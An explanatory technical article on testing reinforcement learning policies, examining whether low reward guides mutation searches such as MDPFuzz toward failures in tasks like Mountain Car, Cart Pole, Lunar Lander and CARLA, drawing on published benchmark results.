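# Reward as a signal for finding failures when testing reinforcement learning policies

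## Rewards, failures and tests of a trained policy

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The software takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, which scores the result. Over many attempts, the training procedure adjusts the software so that it collects more reward. Engineers have used the method for game playing, robot control and autonomous driving. Training produces a decision rule, called the policy. The policy is usually a neural network, and reading its weights gives little idea of how it will behave.

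A trained policy can do well on average and still crash in a few rare situations. Testers want to find those situations before deployment, but they cannot try everything, and random testing finds failures slowly once the policy is good. Many test methods therefore use reward to guide the search towards situations where the policy scores badly, on the assumption that failures lie close to them. Whether that assumption holds depends on the task.

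### The Mountain Car task

Mountain Car goes back to Andrew Moore's PhD thesis of 1990. A car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The software library Gymnasium includes a standard version, which Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page specifies in full. The state, meaning what the policy observes at each moment, consists of two numbers: the car's position, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity, between −0.07 and 0.07. At every time step the policy chooses one of three actions, which are to accelerate left, to coast, or to accelerate right. The environment then updates the state:

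new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × a − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

new position = position + new velocity

Here a is −1, 0 or 1 for the three actions. The last term in the first line is gravity, which reaches 0.0025 on the steepest slope. That is two and a half times the engine's push, so the car has to reverse up the left-hand hill and rock back and forth until it has enough speed.

The reward is −1 for every time step. An episode is one run of the policy, and here it ends when the car reaches position 0.5 or after 200 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so a car that arrives on step 120 has a return of −120. If the car never arrives, the return is −200 and the tester counts the episode as a failure.

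In Mountain Car, the reward and the failure condition measure nearly the same thing, since both depend on how long the car takes. In most tasks, they are less closely related. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2022) separates functional faults, in which the policy enters an unsafe state, from reward faults, in which the return falls below a chosen threshold. Its example is a driverless car that runs a stop sign. If the reward depends on arrival time, the car may earn more by running the sign because it arrives sooner. A car that arrives safely but an hour late has a reward fault but no functional fault. A tester who cares about safety therefore needs a definition of failure that does not depend on the return.

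### What a test consists of

To run a test, the tester sets up a scenario, lets the policy act until the episode ends, and applies a failure oracle, a rule for deciding whether the episode counts as a failure.

A scenario in Mountain Car is a starting position and a starting velocity. The standard version draws the position at random between −0.6 and −0.4 and starts the car at rest. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, test positions from −1 to 0 and velocities from −0.05 to 0.05. Scenarios in other tasks take more numbers to describe. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use 15 numbers for BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot on rough ground, and 66 for the driving simulator CARLA, where the scenario covers the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. The simulated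 humanoid that Lin and colleagues test takes 47. Testing every combination of just two values for each of those 47 numbers would require about 140 trillion runs.

Testers define the oracle case by case. For CARLA, *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) counts a collision with a vehicle or a building as a failure. Kang and colleagues also count an episode in which the car doesn't reach its destination within 200 steps. A car that pulls over and stays there passes under the first oracle but fails under the second, so a failure rate means little unless the oracle is reported too.

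Both oracles judge whole episodes rather than single decisions. Pang and colleagues give a good reason for this. They took a driving policy that had won a CARLA competition track, ran it 1,000 times for 100 frames, and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. No run ended in a collision with one frame altered, but 11.5% did with half the frames altered. A policy can often recover from an odd decision, so a test that flagged every such decision would report many harmless faults.

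Testers usually change only the start of an episode, because later changes can make the test unrealistic. Pang and colleagues point out that moving another vehicle halfway through an episode breaks the coherence between one frame and the next, so a crash that follows may have no counterpart on a real road. Zolfagharian and colleagues object on similar grounds to adversarial attacks, which perturb what the agent observes during the episode and can produce states that would never arise. Lin and colleagues allow no changes after the agent's first action, which excludes a sudden gust of wind in mid-episode unless the scenario specifies it from the beginning. The start must also be realistic, and some sequence of actions must be able to succeed from it.

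Let x be a scenario and G(x) the return that the policy collects from x. F(x) is 1 if the policy fails from x and 0 if it does not. In Mountain Car, a start from which the car arrives on step 120 has G(x) = −120 and F(x) = 0, and a start from which it never arrives has G(x) = −200 and F(x) = 1.

The notation assumes that the same x always produces the same episode. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) ensures this by defining x as a starting state and a key that fixes every random number the simulator will draw. It also makes the policy deterministic, so that the policy always takes its most likely action. Without such measures, the same scenario may pass on one run and fail on the next, so the tester is instead interested in the probability of failure from x. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) defines the problem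 in terms of this probability, with chance events that the tester can neither see nor control.

Testers often produce a new scenario by mutation, a small random change to an old one. Mutation testing is a different activity, in which the tester plants faults in the agent or its training and checks whether a set of tests can distinguish the faulty agents from the sound ones. It is the subject of *muPRL* (2024) and *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023).

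### The cost of random testing

The simplest way to look for failures is random testing, which draws scenarios from some distribution, runs the policy on each, and stops when F(x) = 1. The failure rate p is the share of scenarios from that distribution in which the policy fails. If the draws are independent, the first failure comes on test n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p, and finding it takes 1/p tests on average. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that average is 1,000 tests.

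The number of runs needed to see a failure can differ widely from the average. After 1,000 runs at that failure rate, the chance of having seen no failure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. At a failure rate of p, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs roughly 3/p runs, which is 3,000 here.

The formula can be compared with measurements by Lin and colleagues, who ran 100,000 random tests on each of four policies and counted the failures. They also measured how many random tests it took to reach the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. Two of the policies were for Mountain Car and the humanoid. The other two balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole) and land a spacecraft on a pad (Lunar Lander).

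| Task | Failures in 100,000 tests | 1/p | Measured average to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 442 | 491.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 610 | 532.8 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 1,786 | 2,177.1 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 893 | 1,261.3 |

The loose fit is expected, because the waiting time for a rare event has a standard deviation about equal to its mean. An average over 20 repetitions therefore has a standard error of about 22%. Only the humanoid figure deviates by much more than this, at 41% above 1/p, and it is still within two standard errors.

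A failure rate depends on both the policy and the distribution of scenarios used to test it. Kang and colleagues report a rate of 1.1% for their Mountain Car policy, about twenty times the rate in the table. The two results are compatible because they trained a different policy and varied only the starting position. Random testing therefore finds Mountain Car failures quickly in their set-up, but much less quickly in the one used for the table.

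Random testing takes longer to find a failure as a policy improves. Uesato and colleagues trained five humanoid agents to stand without falling, and the median agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than were used to train the agent. The expected time to find a failure was 77 hours. A tester who ran fewer episodes would probably have seen no failures and wrongly concluded that the agent did not fall. Even if no failures occur, a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that the failure rate is below ε, so a car maker who must show fewer than one crash per 100 million miles has to drive about 100 million miles.

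How much this matters depends on how much time and money each run takes. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, random testing ran about 627,000 Mountain Car episodes in 12 hours but only about 2,400 CARLA episodes, or one every 18 seconds. Such run times are common. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also puts a single simulator run at up to tens of seconds. At 18 seconds a run, a failure rate of 0.1% means an average wait of 1,000 runs, or five hours, for one failure. At one failure in 110,000 runs, the average wait is more than three weeks. Physical tests, with a real vehicle and a human supervisor on board, cost far more.

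### Why return is an attractive guide

Nearly all runs pass, so a tester has to learn something from the passing runs to do better than chance. F offers almost nothing to learn from, because it is 0 for every successful episode and does not show which ones came closest to failure. Uesato and colleagues give this as their reason for not using classical methods for rare events, such as the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the cases that have scored highest so far. These methods rely on a continuous score, which a rare yes-or-no signal like F does not provide.

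Return can show how close a successful run came to failing. Suppose the car in Mountain Car reaches the flag on step 110 from one start and on step 195 from another. F is 0 for both, but G is −110 for the first and −195 for the second, which came within a few steps of running out of time. A tester with a limited budget would sensibly try more starts near the second.

The return also takes almost no extra work to compute. The environment already produces a reward at every step, so the tester only has to add the rewards up. The tester doesn't need to train an extra model or collect a history of labelled failures first.

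The tester also does not need to see inside the policy. Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish white-box testing, which requires the model's internals and its training data, from data-box testing, which requires only the training data, and black-box testing, which requires neither. A method that follows return can be black-box. In MDPFuzz, a search method of this kind, the tester observes the sequence of states and the total reward of each episode, but not the network, the rules of the environment or the reward formula. This helps when the policy's supplier will not disclose the network. If the supplier also withholds the reward, the tester must write a substitute, which may grade episodes differently from the reward used to train the policy.

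Pang and colleagues explicitly assume that a low cumulative reward suggests a high risk of catastrophic failure. This is reasonable, since designers usually penalise collisions, falls and traffic violations, and a policy that is getting into trouble will tend to lose points. But a return adds up everything the designer chose to reward, including speed and progress, and the stop-sign example shows that some of these rewards can favour unsafe behaviour.

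For the return G to guide a search for failures, the scenarios that the policy passes with a lower G must tend to lie nearer to scenarios it fails. Following the return downhill then leads towards a failure. Even if failed episodes have the lowest returns of all, that fact doesn't help a tester who has not yet found one. If low-return passes are not closer to failures, the tester uses up the test budget on scenarios in which the policy is merely slow or clumsy, and random testing might have done better. Before relying on the return, the tester therefore has to establish when a low G helps to find F = 1.

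## Run a mutation search guided by reward

Fuzzing is an old software-testing technique in which a tool runs a program on many randomly altered inputs, keeps the inputs that make the program do something new, and alters those again. Pang and colleagues built MDPFuzz to fuzz trained policies. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. MDPFuzz's inputs are scenarios, and the return largely determines which scenarios it mutates and which mutants it keeps.

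The search relies on the assumption described earlier that, in Pang and colleagues' words, a "low cumulative reward suggests a high risk of catastrophic failures." They don't measure how often this holds. They say a tester can use another definition of failure as long as the failing states bring reasonably low rewards. The search would therefore be poorly suited to finding cases where a car increases its return by running a stop sign.

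### The search loop

The search goes through the following steps:

1. Draw a number of scenarios at random. These are the seeds, and together they form the seed pool.
2. Run the policy from each seed and from a slightly perturbed copy of it. Store the seed's return, and use the difference between the two returns to estimate its sensitivity.
3. Pick a seed at random, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
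4. Mutate the seed and check that the mutant is a valid scenario.
5. Run the policy from the mutant.
6. If the policy fails, record the mutant as a failure.
7. If the policy passes, add the mutant to the pool when its return is lower than its parent's or when its sequence of states is new. Otherwise discard it.
8. Estimate the sensitivity of any mutant that joins the pool, and return to step 3 until the time runs out.

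Pang and colleagues spent two hours filling the pool and 12 hours on the loop.

The validity check in step 4 depends on the task. In BipedalWalker, Pang and colleagues keep the first 20 frames flat so that the robot can't fall immediately, and put flat ground between any two hurdles. In CARLA, the simulator rejects abnormal starts. The tested car begins at rest among vehicles that will not cause a crash, so the policy can always avoid a collision by staying put. If the oracle also includes failure to arrive, as Kang and colleagues' does, staying put is no longer a solution, and the tester has to show in some other way that the scenario is solvable.

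### How the search picks a seed

The sensitivity of a scenario x measures how much the return changes when the start changes slightly:

sensitivity(x) = |G(x) − G(x + d)| / ‖d‖

Here d is a small random change to the numbers that describe the scenario, and ‖d‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The chance of picking a seed as the next parent is its sensitivity divided by the total sensitivity of the pool.

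The reasoning is that if a small change to a scenario sharply changes a policy's return, the policy is unstable around that scenario and is likely to behave differently across the scenario's mutants. Kang and colleagues provide some support for this in their benchmark, where they report that MDPFuzz does better on seeds whose return is highly sensitive to small changes.

The formula takes the absolute value of the change in reward, so a seed whose perturbed copy scores 12 points higher gets the same sensitivity as one whose copy scores 12 points lower. The estimate also comes from a single random direction. That is a fair sample in Mountain Car, which has only two numbers to change. In CARLA, where Kang and colleagues mutate 63 numbers, a seed may look stable because the one perturbation happened not to affect the vehicle that matters.

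Sensitivity also doesn't account for the level of the return. If small changes to a seed with a return of −195 make no difference to the return, the seed has a low sensitivity and is rarely picked, even though it came within five steps of failing. By contrast, CureFuzz, a related tool described in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), gives extra weight to seeds with a low return.

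The search stores a seed's sensitivity when the seed joins the pool and never updates it. Producing 50 useless mutants therefore doesn't lower a seed's chance of being picked again. That chance falls only as newer seeds join the pool.

### Which mutants stay in the pool

The search uses return a second time in step 7, where it keeps a passing mutant if it scores lower than its parent. This comparison ignores the rest of the pool. For example, the search keeps a mutant with a return of −115 if its parent scored −110, even if the pool is full of seeds near −190. If the parent scored −195, the search discards a mutant with a return of −190 and familiar states, even though that mutant may be one of the lowest-scoring scenarios so far.

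Comparing each mutant's return with its parent's lets the search pursue lower returns from many starting points at once. If the tool compared each mutant with the lowest return in the pool, a single low-scoring seed would block mutants of other seeds even when they scored below their parents. But the parent rule accepts any drop, however small, so a mutant that arrives one step later than its parent joins the pool and needs another run to estimate its sensitivity.

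Failing scenarios don't go back into the pool, so the search never mutates a failure to find how far the failing region extends. The search can still repeat nearly the same failure, because the parent stays in the pool with its sensitivity unchanged and can be picked again.

The published pseudo-code applies the failure oracle only to mutants. It uses the perturbed copies only for their return, to estimate sensitivity. These copies are valid tests if they pass the same validity check, and the tester has already run them, so it makes sense to apply the oracle to them too.

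### The novelty test

A search that kept only lower-scoring mutants could get stuck. MDPFuzz therefore also keeps a mutant if the policy passed through an unfamiliar sequence of states. Measuring familiarity directly, by comparing the new sequence with every stored one, is slow. When Pang and colleagues timed this on CARLA sequences of 100 frames, one check took 54 seconds with 1,000 stored sequences and 157 seconds with 3,000.

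Their alternative is to estimate a probability density, which is high for sequences like those already seen and low for unusual ones. The Markov property makes this manageable. If each state depends only on the one before, the density of a whole sequence s₀, s₁, …, s_M splits into short pieces:

p(s₀, …, s_M) = p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ), for t from 0 to M − 1

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the present one, so the tool only has to estimate how common single states and pairs of consecutive states are. In the CARLA example, a state has 17 numbers, so the two models take 17 and 34 numbers as input instead of the 1,700 in a full sequence. Both are Gaussian mixture models, which describe a distribution as a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves.

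If the density of a passing mutant's sequence is below a threshold, the mutant joins the pool and the tool updates both models. In an example from Pang and colleagues with a threshold of 0.01, a sequence with a density of 0.008 counts as new. The update raises its density to 0.048, so the next similar sequence no longer counts as new and joins the pool only if it has a lower return. The update is incremental, and a check takes 0.25 seconds regardless of how many sequences came before.

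Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, rebuilt the tool and found that most densities were close to either zero or infinity. The formula makes this likely because it multiplies so many fractions. If 100 fractions are each 10% above 1, their product is about 13,800, and if each is 10% below 1, it is about 0.00003. The threshold then does little more than separate very low densities from very high ones, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 made little difference in their tests. They also found that the original code caps every fraction at 1, which the formula does not. With the cap, the density can only fall during an episode, so long episodes will tend to look new.

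A quarter of a second is negligible in CARLA, where the original search tested about one mutant every 12 seconds. In faster simulators, the novelty test can take longer than the tests themselves. In Mazouni and colleagues' experiments, it more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA. Lin and colleagues found a longer delay with their simulated humanoid, whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps. MDPFuzz took about 553 seconds to analyse one test, whereas a random test took about 0.3 seconds. Preparing their 2,000 seeds would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched the novelty test off.

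Switching it off may do little harm, since Mazouni and colleagues' rebuilt version found at least as many failures without it. A tester with a fast simulator can reasonably start with the return alone and use the time saved for more runs.

### An invented example in Mountain Car

The numbers in this example are made up. Scenarios come from the ranges that Lin and colleagues use, which are 1 wide for position and 0.1 wide for velocity. The tester first divides each change by the width of its range, because otherwise the length of d would depend almost entirely on position.

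The pool has two seeds, A and B. The tester adds 0.03 to the position and 0.004 to the velocity of each. Dividing these changes by the widths gives 0.03 and 0.04, so d has a length of 0.05.

| Seed | Position, velocity | Return | Perturbed return | Sensitivity | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.80, 0 | −110 | −113 | 3 / 0.05 = 60 | 20% |
| B | −0.40, 0 | −150 | −162 | 12 / 0.05 = 240 | 80% |

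The search will probably pick B. Suppose it does so twice and then picks one of B's offspring:

| Mutant | Parent | Position, velocity | Return | Parent's return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | −0.36, 0.003 | −171 | −150 | Kept |
| D | B | −0.45, −0.002 | −141 | −150 | Dropped |
| E | C | −0.31, 0.001 | −200 | −171 | Recorded as a failure |

C passes and scores lower than B, so it joins the pool. The tester perturbs C by the same amount and gets a return of −189, which gives a sensitivity of 18 / 0.05 = 360. The selection chances are now 9% for A, 36% for B and 55% for C.

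The search drops D because it scores higher than its parent, B, and leads the car through familiar states. If D had been a mutant of A, the search would have kept it, because its return of −141 is lower than A's −110. The search would also have kept D if the car had reached the flag by an unfamiliar route.

The car never arrives when it starts from E, so the search records E as a failure and leaves it out of the pool. The search has now used eight runs: four for the seeds, three for the mutants and one to measure the sensitivity of C.

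The search succeeds in this example because returns fall steadily as the starts get closer to the failure. If the car had arrived quickly from every start except those right next to E, B and C would not have had lower returns, and the search would have found E only by luck.

### What the original experiments found

Pang and colleagues tested five models, three of them trained with reinforcement learning. One of these three was for Coop Navi, a task in which three agents have to reach a set of landmarks without bumping into each other. Of the other two models, one was a CARLA driver that learned by imitating an expert, unlike the second CARLA driver they tested. The other was the model for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, and consists of 45 neural networks that learned from labelled examples. The search can test models trained in these other ways because it only requires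 an environment that computes a return, even if the model wasn't trained on that return.

The table gives averages over three 12-hour runs. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model under test | Frames per episode | Mutants run | Failures | Failures per 1,000 mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 100 | 3,477 | 161.7 | 46.5 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 200 | 3,167 | 88.0 | 27.8 |
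| BipedalWalker | 300 | 6,602 | 124.0 | 18.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 100 | 161,543 | 135.7 | 0.84 |
| Coop Navi | 100 | 531,200 | 80.7 | 0.15 |

Pang and colleagues report 598 failure-triggering sequences in total. The averages add up to about 590, so the total presumably comes from one run per model.

The search picked its scenarios because they looked promising, so the last column does not measure failure rates. The CARLA policy's 46.5 failures per 1,000 mutants, for example, do not establish how often it would crash in scenarios drawn from a stated distribution.

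The search finds failures, but the counts do not measure how much the return contributed, because the original evaluation has no random-testing baseline. The closest substitute is the two hours of random sampling that filled the seed pool. For the CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning, that sampling found one failure, while the search that followed averaged about 27 per two hours. The gap is large, but a rate estimated from one failure is very uncertain, and some of the search's failures may be near-copies of each other.

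The evaluation compares the full search with a version that keeps a mutant only if it lowers the return. On ACAS Xu, the two found similar numbers of failures for the first four hours. The return-only version then found hardly any new failures and stopped, because it had run out of seeds that could lower the return further. The full search found 37 more failures in the remaining eight hours. The published algorithm has no step for removing seeds, so the program Pang and colleagues ran presumably differed from it.

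Mazouni and colleagues reviewed the code and found a bug that gives a stronger reason for caution. In Coop Navi, the pool stored references to the starting states instead of copies, so the states changed as each episode ran and the pool filled up with the final states of earlier episodes. Mutating a final state is likely to produce a very short run. They could reproduce the original pattern of results for Coop Navi only with this bug in place, which suggests that it affected the published count. They also found a bug in BipedalWalker that caused about 20% of mutations to leave the scenario unchanged, but fixing it made no difference to the results.

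### Choices left to the tester

Mutation size affects the search most directly. If mutations are too small, a mutant behaves just like its parent and the search keeps repeating the same tests. If they are too large, the parent's sensitivity no longer predicts anything about the mutant, and the search becomes random testing with extra computation. Pang and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to vehicle positions in CARLA, and whole numbers from 0 to 4 to the ground-type codes in BipedalWalker. They use similar noise to estimate sensitivity. This is sensible because a sensitivity measured over a tiny distance may not hold over the distance a mutation covers.

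With whole-number scenarios, the random change is sometimes zero. The sensitivity formula then divides zero by zero, so the tester has to redraw until the scenario changes. The selection probabilities are also undefined if every seed has a sensitivity of zero, which can happen without any bug. In Lin and colleagues' version of Cart Pole, every successful episode earns exactly 500, so all seeds whose perturbed copies also pass have zero sensitivity, and no passing mutant can score lower than its parent. The program needs a fallback, such as picking seeds with equal probability, but the return then no longer guides the search.

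The larger the pool, the more of the budget goes to preparation, because each seed takes two runs. Kang and colleagues start with 10,000 seeds for Mountain Car, 1,000 for BipedalWalker and 100 for CARLA. At 18 seconds a run, preparing 100 CARLA seeds takes an hour, while preparing 10,000 would take 100 hours. But 100 seeds cover few of the possible scenarios when each scenario has 66 numbers, and a search that takes small steps may never reach a group of failures far from every seed.

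A large pool can leave hardly any downhill search to do. In Kang and colleagues' Mountain Car tests, where only the starting position varies, MDPFuzz needed about one mutation on average to reach a failure, because with 10,000 seeds along a single line, almost every failure has a seed right beside it. Preparing the pool can also take more runs than it saves. Lin and colleagues prepare 2,000 passing seeds at two runs each, or 4,000 runs in total, while random testing found its first failure in the same Mountain Car policy after 2,177 runs on average. A tester should count the preparation as part of the test budget, as Mazouni and colleagues do by deducting the 1,000 sampling tests from a total of 5,000.

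Randomness in the simulator can distort both the sensitivity estimate and the retention rule's choices. Suppose the returns from two runs of the same scenario differ by 6 points by chance. With a perturbation of length 0.05, the estimated sensitivity is 120, twice that of seed A in the example above, even if changing the start has no effect. A smaller perturbation makes the error larger. A mutant no harder than its parent will also score lower about half the time, so the retention rule fills the pool with scenarios that scored low only by chance.

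The usual remedy is to fix the simulator's random seed, the number from which it generates chance events. Lin and colleagues use the same seed for every test and vary only the generation of scenarios. But when Mazouni and colleagues fix the randomness in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft always lands on the same terrain, so they find failures only on that terrain. In CARLA they could not remove the randomness completely, because the simulator chooses at random which way other vehicles turn at junctions. In such a simulator, a tester can run each scenario several times and use the average return, though this takes several times as much computation.

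Testers often rescale returns to make them comparable across tasks with different rewards. Converting returns to a range from 0 to 1 doesn't affect MDPFuzz's search. Every sensitivity shrinks by the same factor, so the selection probabilities stay the same, and a mutant that scored below its parent still does. Rescaling matters in tools such as CureFuzz that combine the return with other scores, because it sets the weight of each score. Lin and colleagues normalise the rewards when they run CureFuzz.

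Other kinds of normalisation do harm MDPFuzz. If the tester clips returns at some minimum, all scenarios below it get the same score, so the search can't rank them. Dividing the return by the number of steps is even worse in Mountain Car, because every episode then averages exactly −1 and the search has no signal to follow.

Even with sensible settings, the search can get stuck in one low-reward region. In the invented example, B and C together have 91% of the selection probability after one addition to the pool. Their mutants are likely to be just as sensitive, and each one that stays in the pool increases that region's share. This is useful if the region borders on a failure, but if the policy is only slow there, the search keeps finding slightly slower passes. In Lunar Lander, Lin and colleagues saw MDPFuzz concentrate on the middle of the range, where the policy passed with low returns,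 while the failures lay elsewhere.

Kang and colleagues also warn that guidance by sensitivity may trap the search in a local optimum, a scenario that looks worse for the policy than any small variation of it, although even worse scenarios exist further away. An updated version of MDPFuzz found more CARLA failures than any other tool in their benchmark, but the failures formed only two clusters of behaviour, compared with about six for random testing. A search can therefore keep finding more failures without finding new kinds. A tester can guard against this by plotting where the mutants fall, limiting how often the search may pick the same seed, and reserving part of the budget for new random scenarios.

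## Check whether low reward points to failure in the task at hand

Whether the return can guide a search depends on how it relates to failure in the task. A tester can check this before starting a long search.

Two claims about low reward and failure are easy to confuse. The first is that failing episodes earn less reward than passing ones. The second is that, among the scenarios the policy passes, those close to a failing scenario earn less than the others. A search depends on the second claim, because it has only passes to compare until it finds its first failure.

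### Why the two claims can come apart

In the version of Cart Pole that Lin and colleagues tested, an episode that fails at step t earns t, and one that lasts all 500 steps passes and earns 500. Every failure therefore earns less than every pass, so the return alone is enough to tell them apart. But all passes earn the same return, whether the pole stayed almost upright throughout or came within a fraction of a degree of the 12-degree limit. A passing scenario one small mutation away from a failure has the same return as one far from any failure, so the return can't guide a search from passing scenarios toward failures.

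Failures can also score high while the passes closest to them score low. For example, a driving policy might hesitate at busy junctions and lose points for arriving late, but drive straight through the stop sign when traffic is heaviest and arrive early. A search that moves toward lower returns would still reach the busiest junctions. MDPFuzz would also record the failures there, because it applies the failure oracle to each mutant before it uses the return.

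A short calculation gives an idea of how much the return can help. Suppose the low-return part of the scenario space covers a share q of all scenarios and contains a share s of all failures. If the overall failure rate is p, then

failure rate in the low-return part = p × s / q

Lin and colleagues' Mountain Car policy fails in 0.056% of random scenarios, so random testing needs 1,786 tests on average to find a failure. If the low-return part covered 5% of the scenarios and contained every failure, the failure rate inside it would be 1.12%, and testing only there would take 89 tests on average. If it contained only 2% of the failures, the average would rise to about 4,460 tests, and the tester would do better to ignore the return. Restricting tests to the low-return part therefore helps only if its share of the failures is larger than its share of the scenarios. A real search gains less than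 this calculation implies, because it first has to find the low-return part, and the scenarios it creates by mutation often fall outside that part.

### Return maps for four policies

Lin and colleagues looked at where low returns and failures lie in four tasks. They wanted policies that were good but not perfect, so they repeated the training until 100,000 random tests found at least one failure but fewer than 500. They then ran 10,000 random scenarios for each of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, and plotted the scenarios on a map, coloured by return.

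In Cart Pole, the failures are on the left side of the map and all the passes have the same colour.

The Lunar Lander map is more of a problem for a search guided by low reward. Each scenario is an initial push on the spacecraft, with a horizontal and a vertical component. The failures lie in the lower right of the map, but many passing runs with low returns lie in the middle. This fits MDPFuzz's tendency, noted earlier, to concentrate there.

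The same pattern may explain a result from Mazouni and colleagues. They tested a different Lunar Lander policy on four million evenly spaced pushes and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions, including the lower right corner. They had expected a mutation search to do well on clustered failures, but it found no more than random testing did, and they left the cause open. Clustered failures help a guided search only if the return leads it to them. If this policy also earned low returns in the middle of the map, the returns would not have led the search towards the corner.

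In Mountain Car, the failures cluster near position −0.3 and zero velocity, and low returns surround them. The return falls as a search approaches the failures from any side, which is the pattern reward-guided testing relies on.

Low reward points to failure so well in Mountain Car because the return and the failure condition both depend on how long the car takes. As long as travel time changes gradually with the starting position, starting positions near a failure will also have low returns. A collision or a fall has no such built-in link to the return, so success in Mountain Car is weak evidence that the method will work for a driving policy or a walking robot.

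Each humanoid scenario has 47 numbers, too many to show on a flat map. Lin and colleagues ran 100,000 random scenarios, kept the 10,000 with the lowest returns, and compared all 1,081 pairs of these numbers to find the pair that clustered the failures most tightly. On a map of that pair, some failures lie near passes with medium returns, but passes with high returns also surround them. Lin and colleagues use this to explain why the searches sometimes find a failure quickly and sometimes take much longer.

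The humanoid map is the least reliable of the four. With 1,081 pairs of numbers to choose from, the failures are likely to look clustered in at least one pair by chance. Two scenarios next to each other on the map may also differ greatly in the other 45 numbers. The map leaves out nine-tenths of the scenarios, so even the returns it shows as high are in the lowest tenth.

The other maps also contain few failures. At the measured failure rates, 10,000 random scenarios should include about 23 failures in Cart Pole, 16 in Lunar Lander and six in Mountain Car. Each map also covers only one policy. Lin and colleagues trained more policies with other algorithms and found clusters of failures in similar places, along with some isolated failures, but they don't map those policies' returns. A tester therefore can't assume that a new Mountain Car policy has the same helpful pattern.

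Lin and colleagues argue that reward is a poor guide for well-trained policies because such policies earn high returns nearly everywhere, but their results only partly support this. The Mountain Car policy fails least often of the four, yet its return is the most informative. A more important factor seems to be whether the reward differs between a comfortable pass and a narrow one. Cart Pole's reward would be the same for both, however badly the policy was trained.

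### Tests needed to find the first failure

Lin and colleagues also counted how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. The table compares random testing with MDPFuzz and a quality-diversity search, which looks for low-scoring scenarios across many kinds of behaviour. The fifth column adds the 2,000 seeds that MDPFuzz needs before it starts, and is not in their results.

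| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | MDPFuzz | MDPFuzz plus 2,000 seeds | Quality-diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 492 | 2,341 | 4,341 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 616 | 2,616 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 96 | 2,096 | 656 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 3,268 | 1,789 |

If we leave the seeds aside for now, MDPFuzz's results match the maps. In Cart Pole, where the return doesn't help locate failures, it needs nearly five times as many tests as random testing. In Mountain Car, where low returns surround the failures, it needs less than a twentieth as many. It does about as well as random testing in the other two tasks.

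Lin and colleagues' significance tests compare each method with their own, Prior Random Testing, which first tries the scenarios that look hardest. They don't compare MDPFuzz with random testing. For a rough comparison, we can assume that MDPFuzz's results vary as much as those of random testing, so that the standard error of about 22% calculated earlier applies to both. The gaps in Cart Pole and Mountain Car are then much too large to be due to chance. The gap in Lunar Lander is well within the error, and there is hardly any gap for the humanoid.

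The humanoid results don't establish that MDPFuzz is less reliable than random testing. Its slowest repetition took 5,135 tests, compared with 3,069 for random testing. But when waiting times vary this much and average 1,268, the slowest of 20 repetitions can be expected to take about 4,600 tests, so 5,135 is not unusual.

MDPFuzz does worse than random testing in Cart Pole, probably because a mutant can fail only if its parent is within one mutation of a failure. All 2,000 seeds pass, and most are probably far from any failure. No passing mutant can earn less than its parent, so reward gives the search no guidance, and the pool grows only when the novelty test accepts a mutant. The search therefore stays close to its seeds, while each random test can land on a failure anywhere.

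In Mazouni and colleagues' version of Cart Pole, by contrast, the mutation searches found more failures than random testing in 5,000 tests. Their Cart Pole policy probably failed more often, since they describe Lunar Lander, with a failure rate of about 0.5%, as by far their hardest testing task. When failures are more common, some seeds will have a perturbed copy that fails. If their version used the standard reward of one point per step, almost no other seeds would have any sensitivity. The search would pick the seeds with failing copies repeatedly and find more failures near the known ones. This would increase the number of failures, which Mazouni and colleagues counted, but it wouldn't help find the first one, which Lin and colleagues measured.

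The Mountain Car result depends heavily on how the seeds are counted. Lin and colleagues state that the quality-diversity search's count includes its preparation, but they don't say this about MDPFuzz. MDPFuzz's count can't include the seeds, because three of its four averages are below 2,000.

With the seeds included, MDPFuzz needs 2,096 tests in Mountain Car, which is 4% fewer than random testing and well within the error. Counting the perturbed copies adds another 2,000 runs and makes MDPFuzz clearly slower than random testing. The seeds also affect the comparison of reported times. MDPFuzz took 4.7 seconds on average to find its first Mountain Car failure, compared with 10.3 seconds for random testing, but running the 2,000 seeds alone would take more than nine seconds at random testing's speed.

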